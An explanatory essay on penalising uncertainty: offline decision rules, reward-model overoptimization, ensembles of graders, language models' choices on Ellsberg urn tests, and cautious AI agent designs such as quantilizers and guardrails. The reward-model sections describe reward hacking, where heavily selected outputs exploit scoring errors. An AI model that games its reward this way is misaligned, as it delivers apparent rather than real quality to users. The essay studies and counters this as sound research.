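| Raw success rate | 0.60 | 0.75 | B |
| Success rate minus one standard error | 0.55 | 0.53 | A |
| Success rate plus one standard error | 0.65 | 0.97 | B |
| Posterior mean, uniform prior | 0.60 | 0.67 | B |
| Posterior mean, Beta(10,10) prior | 0.58 | 0.54 | A |

The posterior mean is the success rate she should expect after combining her prior with the log. A Beta(10,10) prior has the same effect as adding ten imaginary successes and ten failures to each action's record, much as BeerAdvocate added imaginary reviews. The uniform prior, under which every success rate is equally likely, adds one of each.

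The penalty and the Beta(10,10) prior both rank A above B, so an engineer who subtracts a standard error chooses as if she believed that most actions succeed about half the time. If she adds equal numbers of imaginary successes and failures, A overtakes B once she has added about seven in total. If she subtracts a penalty instead, A overtakes B once it reaches 0.9 standard errors.

The prior's mean matters as well as its strength. If she believed that actions like these succeed at least 60% of the time on average, B would have the higher posterior mean however strongly she believed it, and the penalty would be a mistake. The penalty stands in for a belief that little-tested actions are probably worse than they look and worse than A, so it is justified only to the extent that this belief is.

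Someone with a correct prior doesn't need to penalize uncertainty. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that, averaged over the prior, no policy, pessimistic or otherwise, beats choosing the action with the highest posterior mean. Pessimism is therefore a tool for people who have logged data but don't trust any particular prior.

### What the penalty guarantees

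The naive rule can fail even when the log contains many trials of the best action. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a case in which the best action always gives a reward of 0.5 and every other action gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Suppose the log contains 400 trials of the best action and one trial of each of ten others. There is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten gave 1 in its only trial. If so, the naive rule picks an action that is worth 0.25 on average, and more trials of the best action wouldn't help.

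Subtracting a penalty of 1/√n from each action's score, where n is the number of trials, keeps a lucky action from outscoring the best one. The lucky action, tried once, drops from 1 to 0, while the best action, tried 400 times, drops only from 0.5 to 0.45.

Suppose each option's estimate lies within some distance b of its true value, where b is larger for options with fewer trials, and the engineer picks the option with the highest estimate minus b.

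1. The chosen option's true value is at least its estimate minus its b.
2. That figure is at least the best option's estimate minus the best option's b, because the chosen option scored highest.
3. The best option's estimate is at least its true value minus its b.
4. So the chosen option is worse than the best one by at most twice the best option's b.

The same steps give limits for the naive rule and for an optimistic rule that adds b.

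| Rule | Picks the highest | Loses at most |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | estimate − b | 2 × b of the best option |
| Naive | estimate | b of the best option + b of the chosen option |
| Optimistic | estimate + b | 2 × b of the chosen option |

With pessimism, the engineer needs good data only on the best option. With the naive rule she needs good data on every option, because she could end up choosing any of them. The argument also works if she compares her choice with an option other than the best. So even when the log hardly covers the best option, pessimism does nearly as well as the best of the options that the log covers well.

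*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) proved results of this kind for policies, which are rules that prescribe an action in every situation. It traces the failure of naive methods to the optimizer's curse. One large overestimate can ruin the choice, but underestimates do little harm as long as one good policy has a reasonably accurate score.

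Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, studied sequential decisions. At each step, their method subtracts as a penalty the bonus that upper confidence bound methods add to encourage exploration. The loss relative to the best policy depends on the penalties along the path that policy would take, so sparse data elsewhere do not increase it. They also proved that, for one class of problems, no method can do much better.

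Buckman and colleagues distinguish penalties for uncertainty from a kind that researchers had used more often, which lowers a policy's score the further it departs from the behaviour in the log. The difference resembles the one between a caution margin and status quo bias. A penalty for uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, but a penalty for departing from past behaviour does not, so the latter may never lead to the best policy, even with unlimited data.

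### When optimism does as well

In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) proved that the pessimistic, naive and optimistic rules all come close to the best possible worst-case result. This seems to contradict the preceding discussion, since by this criterion an engineer could add the standard error instead of subtracting it and do about as well.

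The limits in the last table show how both results can be true. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of trials each option has and let any option be the best, including the one with the fewest trials. In the worst case, the best option may have the largest b, and so may the chosen one. All three limits then become twice the largest b, and no rule can do much better, because the log contains almost no information about the best option. Buckman and colleagues and Jin and colleagues measure the loss against how well the log covers the best option, and pessimism has the advantage when that coverage is good.

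Which rule to use therefore depends on whether good options are likely to have been tried often. Xiao and colleagues simulated logs of 100 options. Pessimism did best when the log contained many trials of a good option and few of the others, while optimism did best when it contained few trials of the good options and many of the rest. They also proved that no rule is close to the best on every problem.

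With two options, pessimism and optimism each won on half of the problems. As the number of options grew, pessimism's share approached 100%. Pessimism can do well if the log has enough data on one good option, whereas optimism needs enough data to rule out all the bad ones. If five of ten options are chosen at random to get plenty of trials, pessimism has the better guarantee at least 99.6% of the time, because only one of the 252 possible selections consists of the five worst options.

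Real logs are rarely random. Doctors and drivers try to choose well, so their logs should cover good options even better than random data would. Buckman and colleagues add that in most realistic problems good policies are rare and nearly all policies are poorly covered, so an overestimated policy is probably a bad one. This assumption is effectively a prior, and it can be wrong. If the people who produced the log gave up on good options after a few bad results, as the hot stove effect predicts, a pessimistic program will avoid those options too.

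Sometimes how often each action appears in the log is a better guide than the results recorded there. If the best action accounts for more than half of the trials, one can pick the most frequent action. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* shows that the loss from doing so shrinks exponentially as the log grows, while the bound on the pessimistic rule's loss shrinks only with the inverse square root of the log's length. An engineer who knows that experts produced the log may do best to copy them.

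### Reward models under heavy selection

Developers of language models face a similar problem. They collect comparisons in which people say which of two responses they prefer, and use them to train a reward model to score responses. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, or generate N responses and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-N). The set of comparisons is fixed, and the search for a high score can be very intensive.

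Random error in the scores would not by itself make a wider search harmful. If the errors were normally distributed with the same variance for every response, the true quality of the chosen response would still rise on average as N grew. Quality can fall only if some poor responses are badly overrated.

Suppose 1 response in 100 is wrong but contains a flourish that leads the reward model to give it the top score. The other 99 are right half the time, and among these the reward model always scores the right ones above the wrong ones.

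| Responses generated | Chance that one has the flourish | Chance that the chosen response is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 4 | 4% | 90% |
| 16 | 15% | 85% |
| 64 | 47% | 53% |
| 512 | 99% | 1% |

Selecting outputs that a reward model scores highly helps a great deal at first, but with enough selection the chosen output nearly always exploits an error in the model. This is called reward hacking.

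The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) traced this rise and fall by letting a large "gold" reward model play the part of human judgment and training smaller ones to imitate it. A more recent set, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and imitators with 0.6 to 4 billion. The gain in true quality followed a simple law:

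gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons, and K measures how far selection or training has moved the outputs from those of the original model. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation brings no gain. More data helps very slowly, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the attainable gain by about 40%.

### Ensembles and penalties

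A common remedy is to train several reward models on the same comparisons and combine their scores. Suppose three models give one response 7, 7 and 7, and another 9, 9 and 4. The second response has the higher average, 7.3, but the first has the higher minimum. The first also ranks higher if half the variance is subtracted from the average, which leaves it at 7 and lowers the second to 4.6. Ranking responses by their minimum score is the maxmin rule applied to the three models.

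Early tests were encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), quality did not decline under either the minimum or the variance penalty, even when answers were selected from as many as 12,500 per prompt. Quality did decline under the plain average when a quarter of the preference labels were noisy. When a language model was trained on the scores instead, preventing the decline also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

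Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a penalty that needs only one reward model. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network makes larger errors on unusual responses, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from the reward model's score. Researchers who want a program to explore add the same kind of error as a bonus. A language model with 3 billion parameters answered three sets of problems. Each table cell gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of responses, then the accuracy with 512.

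| Problems | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Combining the score and the penalty worked best on the school problems, which also supplied the penalty's training data. On the other two sets, it was better to ignore the reward model's score and pick the most typical response. The charity evaluator in titotal's simulation also did better by ignoring speculative programmes.

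A penalty that was too weak reduced accuracy more than one that was too strong. On a scale where 0 is the reward model alone and 1 is the penalty alone, a weight of 0.8 gave 81.0% accuracy on the school problems at 512 responses. Lowering the weight to 0.4 reduced accuracy to 76.0%, while raising it to 1 reduced accuracy only to 79.8%. These results come from small models on problems with checkable answers, so the best weight elsewhere could be quite different.

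### When the measure of uncertainty is wrong

The guarantee for pessimism assumes that b is at least as large as the error. If the measured uncertainty is small where the error is large, subtracting it helps little. For example, if action B had succeeded in all four of its trials, the usual formula would give a standard error of √(1 × 0/4) = 0, and the engineer would score the action at 1.00 with no penalty. Basing the penalty on the number of trials avoids this, but a reward model has no such count for a new response.

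Substitutes for the count differ greatly in quality. In tests by Yu and colleagues on school problems at 512 responses, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.2% to 81.0% when it used the reward model's features, but to at most 74.9% when it used those of a random network. *RewardUQ* (2026) surveys other methods, including reward models that predict a variance as well as a score. That variance captures noise in the preference data, such as disagreement between raters, who may agree closely about a type of response that is rare in the training data and disagree about a common one.

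The scores can also be too high on average. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) examines process reward models, which estimate at each step of a solution how likely it is to reach a correct answer. These models consistently overestimated success, especially on harder problems and for weaker language models. Calibrating them against actual success rates brought the average error close to zero, but the optimizer's curse still applies to the responses with the highest scores.

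Caution in one stage of training may not carry over to the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports more reward hacking in later training when the earlier stage was more conservative, though it tested only three settings and some of its measurements were inconsistent.

### Errors that all the models share

Ensembles also miss errors that all their members share. If three reward models all score a response 10 because they all overrate long answers, the average, the minimum and the variance-penalized average are also 10. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because of such shared errors. Ensembles whose members had separate pretraining (the first stage of training, on general text) did better than ensembles whose members differed only in the final stage, but the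 separately pretrained members still shared some errors.

A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors erode the benefit of numbers. If J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies this to nine language models that graded the same items. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. At that correlation, no number of additional graders could be worth more than 2.6 independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten graders were worth 3.51, and changing the model family, the style of the prompt or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

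Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If three models all score a response 10, its true value may be 10, or it may be 6 with every model scoring it 4 points too high. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two.

They also compared ways of combining five graders that chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The graders picked a right answer for 13 problems with an uncertainty penalty and for 12 with a plain average. The test could easily have missed a real difference, because the small model that wrote the answers solved only about 3% of the problems. Averaging five graders worked better than relying on one.

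Detecting an error shared by the whole ensemble requires outside evidence, such as a known right answer. School mathematics problems have known answers, but most requests to a language model do not, and another model used as the standard makes its own errors. When Afrin and Shihab tried two models as standards, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

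## How language models treat ambiguous and unfamiliar options

Engineers deliberately add penalties for uncertainty to reward models. A language model may also avoid uncertain options without such a penalty, because it learned from human text and from people's ratings of its answers. Researchers have begun to test this by giving models Ellsberg's bets. Most of the models took the urn with known odds almost every time, but the reason is less clear.

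### The urn tests

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put sixteen classic questions from psychology to twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. One was Ellsberg's two-urn bet, with a $20 prize first for drawing a red ball and then for drawing a black one. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, which date from 2023 and 2024, each answered 100 times. All four chose the urn with the known mix of colours every time, for both red and black.

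On each of the other fifteen questions, at least one of the four models did not always give the typical human answer. The table shows how often the models gave that answer on the six questions about preferences.

| Typical human answer | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the known urn for both colours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Take a sure gain, but gamble to avoid a sure loss | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
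| Refuse an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Drive five minutes to save $5 on a $15 item, but not on a $125 one | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but not if both are a month away | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Gamble on a tiny chance of a gain, but pay to avoid a tiny chance of a loss | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, ran a similar test on open models, most of them small: Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 with 7 billion. A typical prompt offered $30 for drawing a red ball and asked the model to choose between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn of 50 balls in an unspecified mix. They varied the prize and the wording and shuffled the order of the two options. Most of the models chose the known urn nearly every time, which Tak and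 colleagues describe as far above typical human levels. In the human experiments where bettors picked their own colour, between 61% and 71% chose the known urn. One version of Olmo3 looked neutral, but it was choosing largely by position in the list, regardless of the bets.

Each test lacks a control that the other has. Tak and colleagues' bets paid only on red, so a model that expected fewer than 25 red balls in the unknown urn would choose the known one without violating expected utility theory. Bini and colleagues offered bets on both colours, but their published prompt always lists the known urn first and does not allow the answer "indifferent". A model that was indifferent between the urns and took the first option would have produced the same 100%, and the Olmo3 result shows that some models choose by position.

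The prompt also told models to treat the two bets as completely separate scenarios. A model could take that to mean two different unknown urns, one short of red balls and the other short of black. It could then prefer the known urn both times and still have consistent probabilities. Neither prompt specifies who filled the unknown urn or why, so models in either test could suspect that it was rigged.

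The strength of the preference is also unclear. A model that chooses the known urn 100 times out of 100 may prefer it only slightly, just as a person who valued it one cent more might choose it every time. Measuring the strength would require a list of choices like the one Kocher and colleagues gave people, whose median switching point was 48%. A model that always prefers the known urn at even odds might switch at 49%, which would make it less averse than the median person.

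### Reasoning and induced emotion

Some models can write out a chain of reasoning, called thinking, before they answer. Tak and colleagues found that thinking made choices more consistent with the conditions behind expected utility, such as not preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. With thinking on and no other intervention, the smaller Qwen3 model switched from a sure amount to a gamble almost exactly when the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure amount. It took stated probabilities nearly at face value and weighed losses about the same as gains, but it still strongly preferred the urn with known odds.

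Qwen3's ambiguity aversion is hard to explain as caution about noisy estimates, because Qwen3 showed almost no risk aversion. In Compte and Postlewaite's model, a chooser who isn't risk averse should require the unfamiliar option to look better by some margin only if the familiar option is better on average. Nothing in the prompt makes the known urn better, so the best margin is zero unless Qwen3's answers reflect an expectation that the unknown urn holds fewer red balls.

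Results from larger and newer models support the same conclusion, though less directly. Bini and colleagues found that newer models answered questions about probability and evidence correctly 41 percentage points more often than older models from the same companies. The newer models also gave the typical human answer to preference questions 27 points more often. If the human-like preferences were a response to the models' own errors, they should have weakened as the errors became rarer. But the 27-point figure pools six preference questions, only one of which is about ambiguity.

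Tak and colleagues also tried to change the models' choices by inducing emotions. Earlier research had found that sadness makes people less averse to ambiguity. To induce sadness, Tak and colleagues either told the model in the prompt to act as a sad person or added a vector associated with sadness to its internal activations while it generated text. In the smaller Qwen3 model, the prompt slightly increased the preference for the known urn, the opposite of the human pattern, while the vector reduced that preference, most of all when the prize was large. The vector had a similar effect on the thinking version of Olmo3, but the larger Qwen3 model behaved erratically.

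Sadness gives a model no information about either urn, so a shift in its choices can't be a better correction for noise. The model may have become more random rather than changed its attitude to ambiguity, since randomness would also move its choices from nearly 100% toward 50%. In the gambling task, strong steering with the fear vector made the smaller Qwen3 model less responsive to average payoffs. To check, a tester could include pairs in which one urn is plainly worse, such as 10 red balls against 25. A model that has lost only its ambiguity aversion should still choose the better urn.

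### Prices for owned and unowned goods

Tak and colleagues' test of the endowment effect comes closest to measuring how models treat what they already have. They asked for the lowest price at which a model would sell an item it had just received, such as a plain mug or a notebook, and the highest price it would pay for the same item if it didn't already have one. People usually ask for more than they would pay, but every model tested asked for less. The smaller Qwen3 model would sell for $5.17 on average and buy for $7.89, so a trader who sold it the items and bought them back at those prices would gain $2.72 on each.

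Tak and colleagues wondered whether the model read "sell" as "get rid of", which would lower the price it quoted. When the prompt instead described the item as an unexpected gift that somebody else wanted to buy, the price was $4.13, still far below $7.89. They suggest that models quote a fair or generous price, instead of bargaining for themselves, because developers train them to be so helpful.

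This test doesn't measure status quo bias, since a model could quote low selling prices and still recommend that a company stay with its current supplier. But the result counts against the idea that models have learned a general attachment to what they have.

### How closely choices follow expected utility

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measured something more general, namely how reliably a model chooses the option that is best by its own beliefs and values. His measure is the number α in a standard formula for noisy choice:

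chance of choosing an option = exp(α × its expected utility) / (sum of the same expression over all the options)

If α is 0, the model chooses at random. As α grows, the model comes closer to always choosing the best option. Suppose utility runs from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best, and two options differ in expected utility by 0.02. The model picks the better one 74% of the time if α is 52, and 90% of the time if α is 110.

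Helzner tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two tasks, choosing insurance claims to investigate and choosing among urn gambles, some with vague odds. He varied the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random when raised, and collected about 300 choices at each of five temperatures. On the urns, GPT-4o's α fell from 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest, and it also fell on the insurance claims. He found no clear trend for Claude on either task, but on the insurance claims his test could reliably have detected only a fall large enough to roughly halve α, so a smaller effect is possible there.

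Helzner warns that a high α on the urns is not evidence that a model is free of ambiguity aversion, because his method infers the model's beliefs from its choices. If a model treated every vague urn as though it held fewer winning balls than it probably does, the method would assign it pessimistic beliefs and still give it a high α, since its choices would fit those beliefs. Helzner says a test for ambiguity aversion would need a model of choice with an explicit parameter for it, such as one based on the maxmin rule. He would also analyse the gambles separately by how vague their odds are.

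### Imitation as an explanation

Many textbooks and articles describe Ellsberg's urns, and they usually note that most people prefer the urn whose mix of balls is known. A model trained on these texts could give the standard answer without comparing the bets. Tak and colleagues raise this possibility for the ultimatum game, in which people reject unfair offers of money. They suggest that most models reproduced the effects of emotion seen in people partly because accounts of the game are common in training data. Bini and colleagues conjecture more generally that training advanced models on human feedback gives them human preferences.

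Describing a bias to a language model can make the model more likely to show it, as Bini and colleagues found in one experiment. They told models to think as rational investors who use expected utility, then asked them three questions about gains and losses. In some prompts, they also summarized the mistakes people make on such questions and told the models to avoid them. These additions lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points and raised the share of human-like answers by about 20 points.

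However, imitation can't be the whole explanation. The endowment effect is also famous, but the models reversed it. People's refusal of a bet to win $110 or lose $100 is just as well known, but GPT-4 accepted that bet every time. Either models imitate some findings and not others, for reasons nobody has identified, or something besides imitation leads them to choose the known urn.

The reasoning that models write out doesn't settle the matter. In one example, Tak and colleagues asked the larger Qwen3 model whether it preferred $20 or $30. In its written reasoning, the model noted that an AI cannot receive money, considered whether the question was a trick, and concluded that the right answer was "Indifferent". It then answered $30. When prompted to be fearful, it discussed how a frightened person would choose. We may learn little from choices like these about what the same model would do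 with a real budget and real tools, when it isn't recognising a famous experiment or playing a character.

### A test that could separate them

If a model's caution corrects for its errors, the caution should change when the errors do. A tester could invent a setting without urns, such as choosing between suppliers of a fictional material, and give the model the exact value of a familiar supplier and noisy measurements of unfamiliar ones. If she reused the commuter's numbers, with the familiar supplier in place of the bus and the unfamiliar ones in place of the trams, and told the model to maximise the average result, the best margin would be 4 if the familiar supplier were worth 1 and −4 if it were worth −1. More precise measurements would bring both margins closer to zero.

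A model that reacts to words such as "unknown" or "new" would require about the same margin in every case before choosing the unfamiliar supplier. A model that corrects for noise would require a smaller margin when the measurements were more precise. If the familiar supplier were worth −1, this model would choose the unfamiliar one even when it looked somewhat worse. The tester could also label a well-measured supplier "untested" and a poorly measured one "established" to see whether the model follows the label or the data.

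The noise in that test comes from the measurements, but the defence also covers the agent's own errors. Helzner's set-up could be used to vary these errors. In his experiments, the model assessed each option in one call and chose among them in a second. Raising the temperature of the first call alone should make the assessments noisier. If the second call included several assessments of each option, the model could notice when they disagree. An error-correcting chooser would then lean toward options whose assessments agree, provided those options are at least as good on average.

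None of the three works tests default bias, exploration or home bias, but similar designs could. For default bias, the tester can assign the current supplier at random and give the model equally full records for both suppliers. To separate attachment to the current supplier from knowledge of it, she can also make the less well-known supplier the current one, as with the commuter whose employer has just given her a tram pass. For exploration, she can let the model choose either once or six times, as in the Horizon Task, and see whether it tries the less-known option more often when it has more choices left.

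To test a model for home bias, a researcher can ask it for the same portfolio advice for clients in different countries. If it told an Australian client to put 30% of her stock portfolio in Australian shares, that advice would score about 0.29 on the usual measure of home bias, compared with 0.76 for Australian investors.

Each of these tests would be more informative if the model acted instead of answering a question. For example, an agent that has to finish a series of programming jobs could choose each time between a software tool with a long record and a new one with a short record. The tester would compare how often it runs each tool with what the same model recommends when asked. If the two differ, the agent's choices are the better guide to how it will behave at work.

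## Should AI agents be cautious toward unfamiliar options?

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions itself, such as placing orders or changing a company's software. Suppose a hospital uses one to buy its medicines. The agent could keep ordering from the wholesaler the hospital has used for years, or it could search the whole market for a better offer. The case for making it cautious runs as follows:

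1. A capable agent compares a very large number of options.
2. Its estimates are least accurate for options unlike those in its records.
3. It can't undo some of its mistakes.
4. So it should switch to an unfamiliar option only if that option looks better by a clear margin, or ask a person first, or stay close to behaviour that people have already tested.

### How far the premises hold

As with reward models, a wide search is dangerous mainly when the agent grossly overrates a few bad options. Suppose one offer in 10,000 is for counterfeit medicine so cheap that it always gets the top score. An agent that looks at 10 offers will find one of these in 1 of every 1,000 searches, but an agent that looks at 50,000 will find one in 99% of searches.

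The second premise is often true. For example, language models answered more accurately when Yu and colleagues penalised unusual responses. But a long record with a wholesaler can be misleading if the wholesaler has changed owners. An agent that has dealt with hundreds of wholesalers may also judge a new one quite well.

The third premise covers only some of what an agent does. The agent can order one box from the new wholesaler and have a laboratory test it, and for such trials an exploration bonus makes more sense than a margin. But nobody can undo the harm once patients have taken a bad batch. Running many copies of an agent adds to this risk. If 500 hospitals run the same model, all 500 copies may misjudge the same wholesaler in the same week, much as a lineage of animals suffers when all its members eat the same poisonous plant.

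As with the commuter's margin, an agent that isn't risk averse gains from caution only if the familiar option is better on average, or if wrongly switching does more harm than wrongly staying. For the hospital, the first condition is plausible because somebody chose the current wholesaler and kept it, and the second because a bad batch is much worse than a slightly high price. Both are less plausible for an agent choosing the colour of a web page.

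### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is designed to keep an agent close to tested behaviour. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, summarises the method. The designer supplies a trusted distribution over actions, such as how often experienced buyers would choose each purchasing plan. The agent ranks the actions by its own estimates of their value and picks at random from the top share q of that distribution.

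Suppose an AI agent is choosing among 1,000 purchasing plans for a hospital. Experienced buyers would choose each plan equally often, and the agent's estimates of each plan's savings are spread evenly from 0 to 100 points. The plan with the highest estimate relies on counterfeit medicine and will lose the hospital 1,000 points.

| Rule | Average estimated saving | Chance of the counterfeit plan | Average result |
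|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the buyers (q = 1) | 50 | 0.1% | 49 |
| Pick from the top 10% | 95 | 1% | 85 |
| Pick from the top 1% | 99.5 | 10% | −0.5 |
| Take the highest estimate | 100 | 100% | −900 |

A quantilizer takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does. Its average harm is therefore at most 1/q times the harm from copying the buyers, even if the designer doesn't know which plan is dangerous. Taylor proved that no other rule that guarantees this harm limit gets a higher average estimate. A rule that took some plan more than 1/q times as often as the buyers do would exceed the harm limit if that plan were the only harmful one. The best a rule can do is take the highest-ranked plans as often as this allows, as a quantilizer does.

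*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten, and asks where trusted distributions come from. Buyers' past orders could supply one for the hospital, but a task that nobody has done before has no comparable record.

The guarantee also depends on how the agent's scores can be wrong. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that a quantilizer has the best guarantee when an option may be much worse than its score but better only by a limited amount. If an option may be much better than its score but worse only by a limited amount, either copying people or choosing the highest-scoring option has a better guarantee.

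Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks whose scores were poor substitutes for what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for instance, a program could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned by imitating the best-scoring games that people had played. They beat a score-maximising program on all three tasks, but clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping robot task, where the quantilizer copied the top 1% of games. Only pinball met the condition for the guarantee, and there the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

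Nobody has shown how to train a quantilizer at the scale of a modern language model. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### The worst plausible world, with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that uses the maxmin rule and can consult a person. The agent assigns a probability to each of its world-models, which are complete descriptions of how its surroundings respond to its actions. It selects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the action with the best worst case across those models.

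| World-model | Probability | Value of the usual wholesaler | Value of the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new one is good | 60% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The new one is good but slow | 25% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The new one sells bad stock | 12% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| The new one is a fraud | 3% | 0.6 | 0 |

On average the new wholesaler is worth 0.75, so an agent that maximised the average would switch. If β is 0.95, the agent considers the top three world-models. The new wholesaler is worth 0.1 in the worst of these, so the agent stays with its current one. If β is 0.8, the agent considers only the top two and switches.

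An agent that always stayed with its current wholesaler would never learn about the new one, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, who may be a person or a program known to be safe. Before each action, the agent randomly picks a world-model and a guess about the mentor's habits, in proportion to how strongly it believes each. It then estimates how well the mentor would do in that world. If that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random amount, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever every action has a worst case of zero.

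Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor, while the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. The agent may also do better. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of ½, the agent learns to favour the first.

Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause an event that has never happened before. The proof uses a world-model that matches the true world exactly until the event occurs and then gives no reward ever again. Experience can't count against this model while the event has not occurred, so if β is high enough, the agent keeps considering it and avoids the event. The chance that this holds for the agent's whole life is at least

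1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the agent's initial probability for the true world and c is the probability of the ruinous copy divided by w. With w at 0.2 and c at 0.1, a β of 0.999 gives a guarantee of 95%, while a β of 0.95 gives no guarantee at all. The designer needs an extreme degree of pessimism unless the agent starts out with a good idea of how the world works.

The result applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent that won't cause the first shipment of counterfeit medicine also won't cause the first cure for a disease unless its mentor takes the decisive step. Cohen and Hutter say they have no practical algorithm except for very simple sets of world-models.

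### Partial knowledge and separate guardrails

Cohen and Hutter's agent must give some probability to an exactly correct description of the world, which is a demanding requirement. Infra-Bayesianism, a research programme that Vanessa Kosoy and the pseudonymous Diffractor introduced in 2020, works with incomplete descriptions. A hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. For example, one hypothesis could be that a wholesaler delivers at least 70% of orders on time, with no assumption about which ones. The agent values an action by its worst average result across the set of distributions, as in the maxmin rule.

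*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) measures such an agent against the best result it could have guaranteed if it had known which hypothesis was true. Suppose the usual wholesaler is sure to deliver at least 60% of orders on time and the new one at least 70%, but the agent has to learn this. A good learner's average approaches 70% or more. Including the weaker hypothesis that the new wholesaler delivers at least half its orders on time does no harm, because the learner's average is still comparable to the strongest true guarantee. However, the agent assumes that anything the hypotheses leave open will go badly. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares such agents with ordinary ones on worst-case results, which the method is designed to improve.

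Caution can also be built into a separate program that can veto the agent's actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider how to use several theories to predict harm when one of them is correct. Averaging the theories' predictions may underestimate the harm if the incorrect theories outweigh the correct one. Using the highest prediction avoids this, but a single implausible theory can then block every action. As a compromise, they propose searching for a theory that is cautious but still plausible.

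One version of the guardrail uses the theory with the highest product of its probability and the harm it predicts. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and predict a 1%, 2% and 60% chance, respectively, that an order harms a patient. The products are 0.007, 0.004 and 0.06, so the guardrail uses the third theory's 60%. With a 10% threshold, it blocks the order, while a guardrail using the weighted average of the predictions, 7.1%, would allow it.

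*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI to play this role. It would have no goals of its own and could act as a guardrail for AI agents and help with research.

### Objections to a cautious agent

A very cautious agent may do nothing useful. Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on an agent choosing among ten slot machines. To resemble cases where profit conflicts with safety, the game ended in an explosion whenever a single payout exceeded a set limit. The most cautious guardrails blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely set off an explosion but earned little. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise predicts that making an agent optimise less would restrict all its planning and lower its performance too much to be worthwhile.

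This is a good objection to applying the same caution everywhere. The hospital's agent could search freely when it drafts orders and apply a margin only to the few orders that reach patients. But a limit that looks strict for one action may be loose for many actions taken together. Bengio and colleagues note that if each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of harm, the chance that at least one causes harm is 93%.

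The same experiment illustrates another objection, that an ideal Bayesian needs no extra margin of caution. At a moderate setting, the main cautious guardrail did about as well as a plain average over the theories, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. We would expect this, because the agent's prior matched the way the experimenters had set up the machines. Pessimism is meant for agents with wrong priors or rough calculations, and the experiment doesn't test those. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation errors as an open problem.

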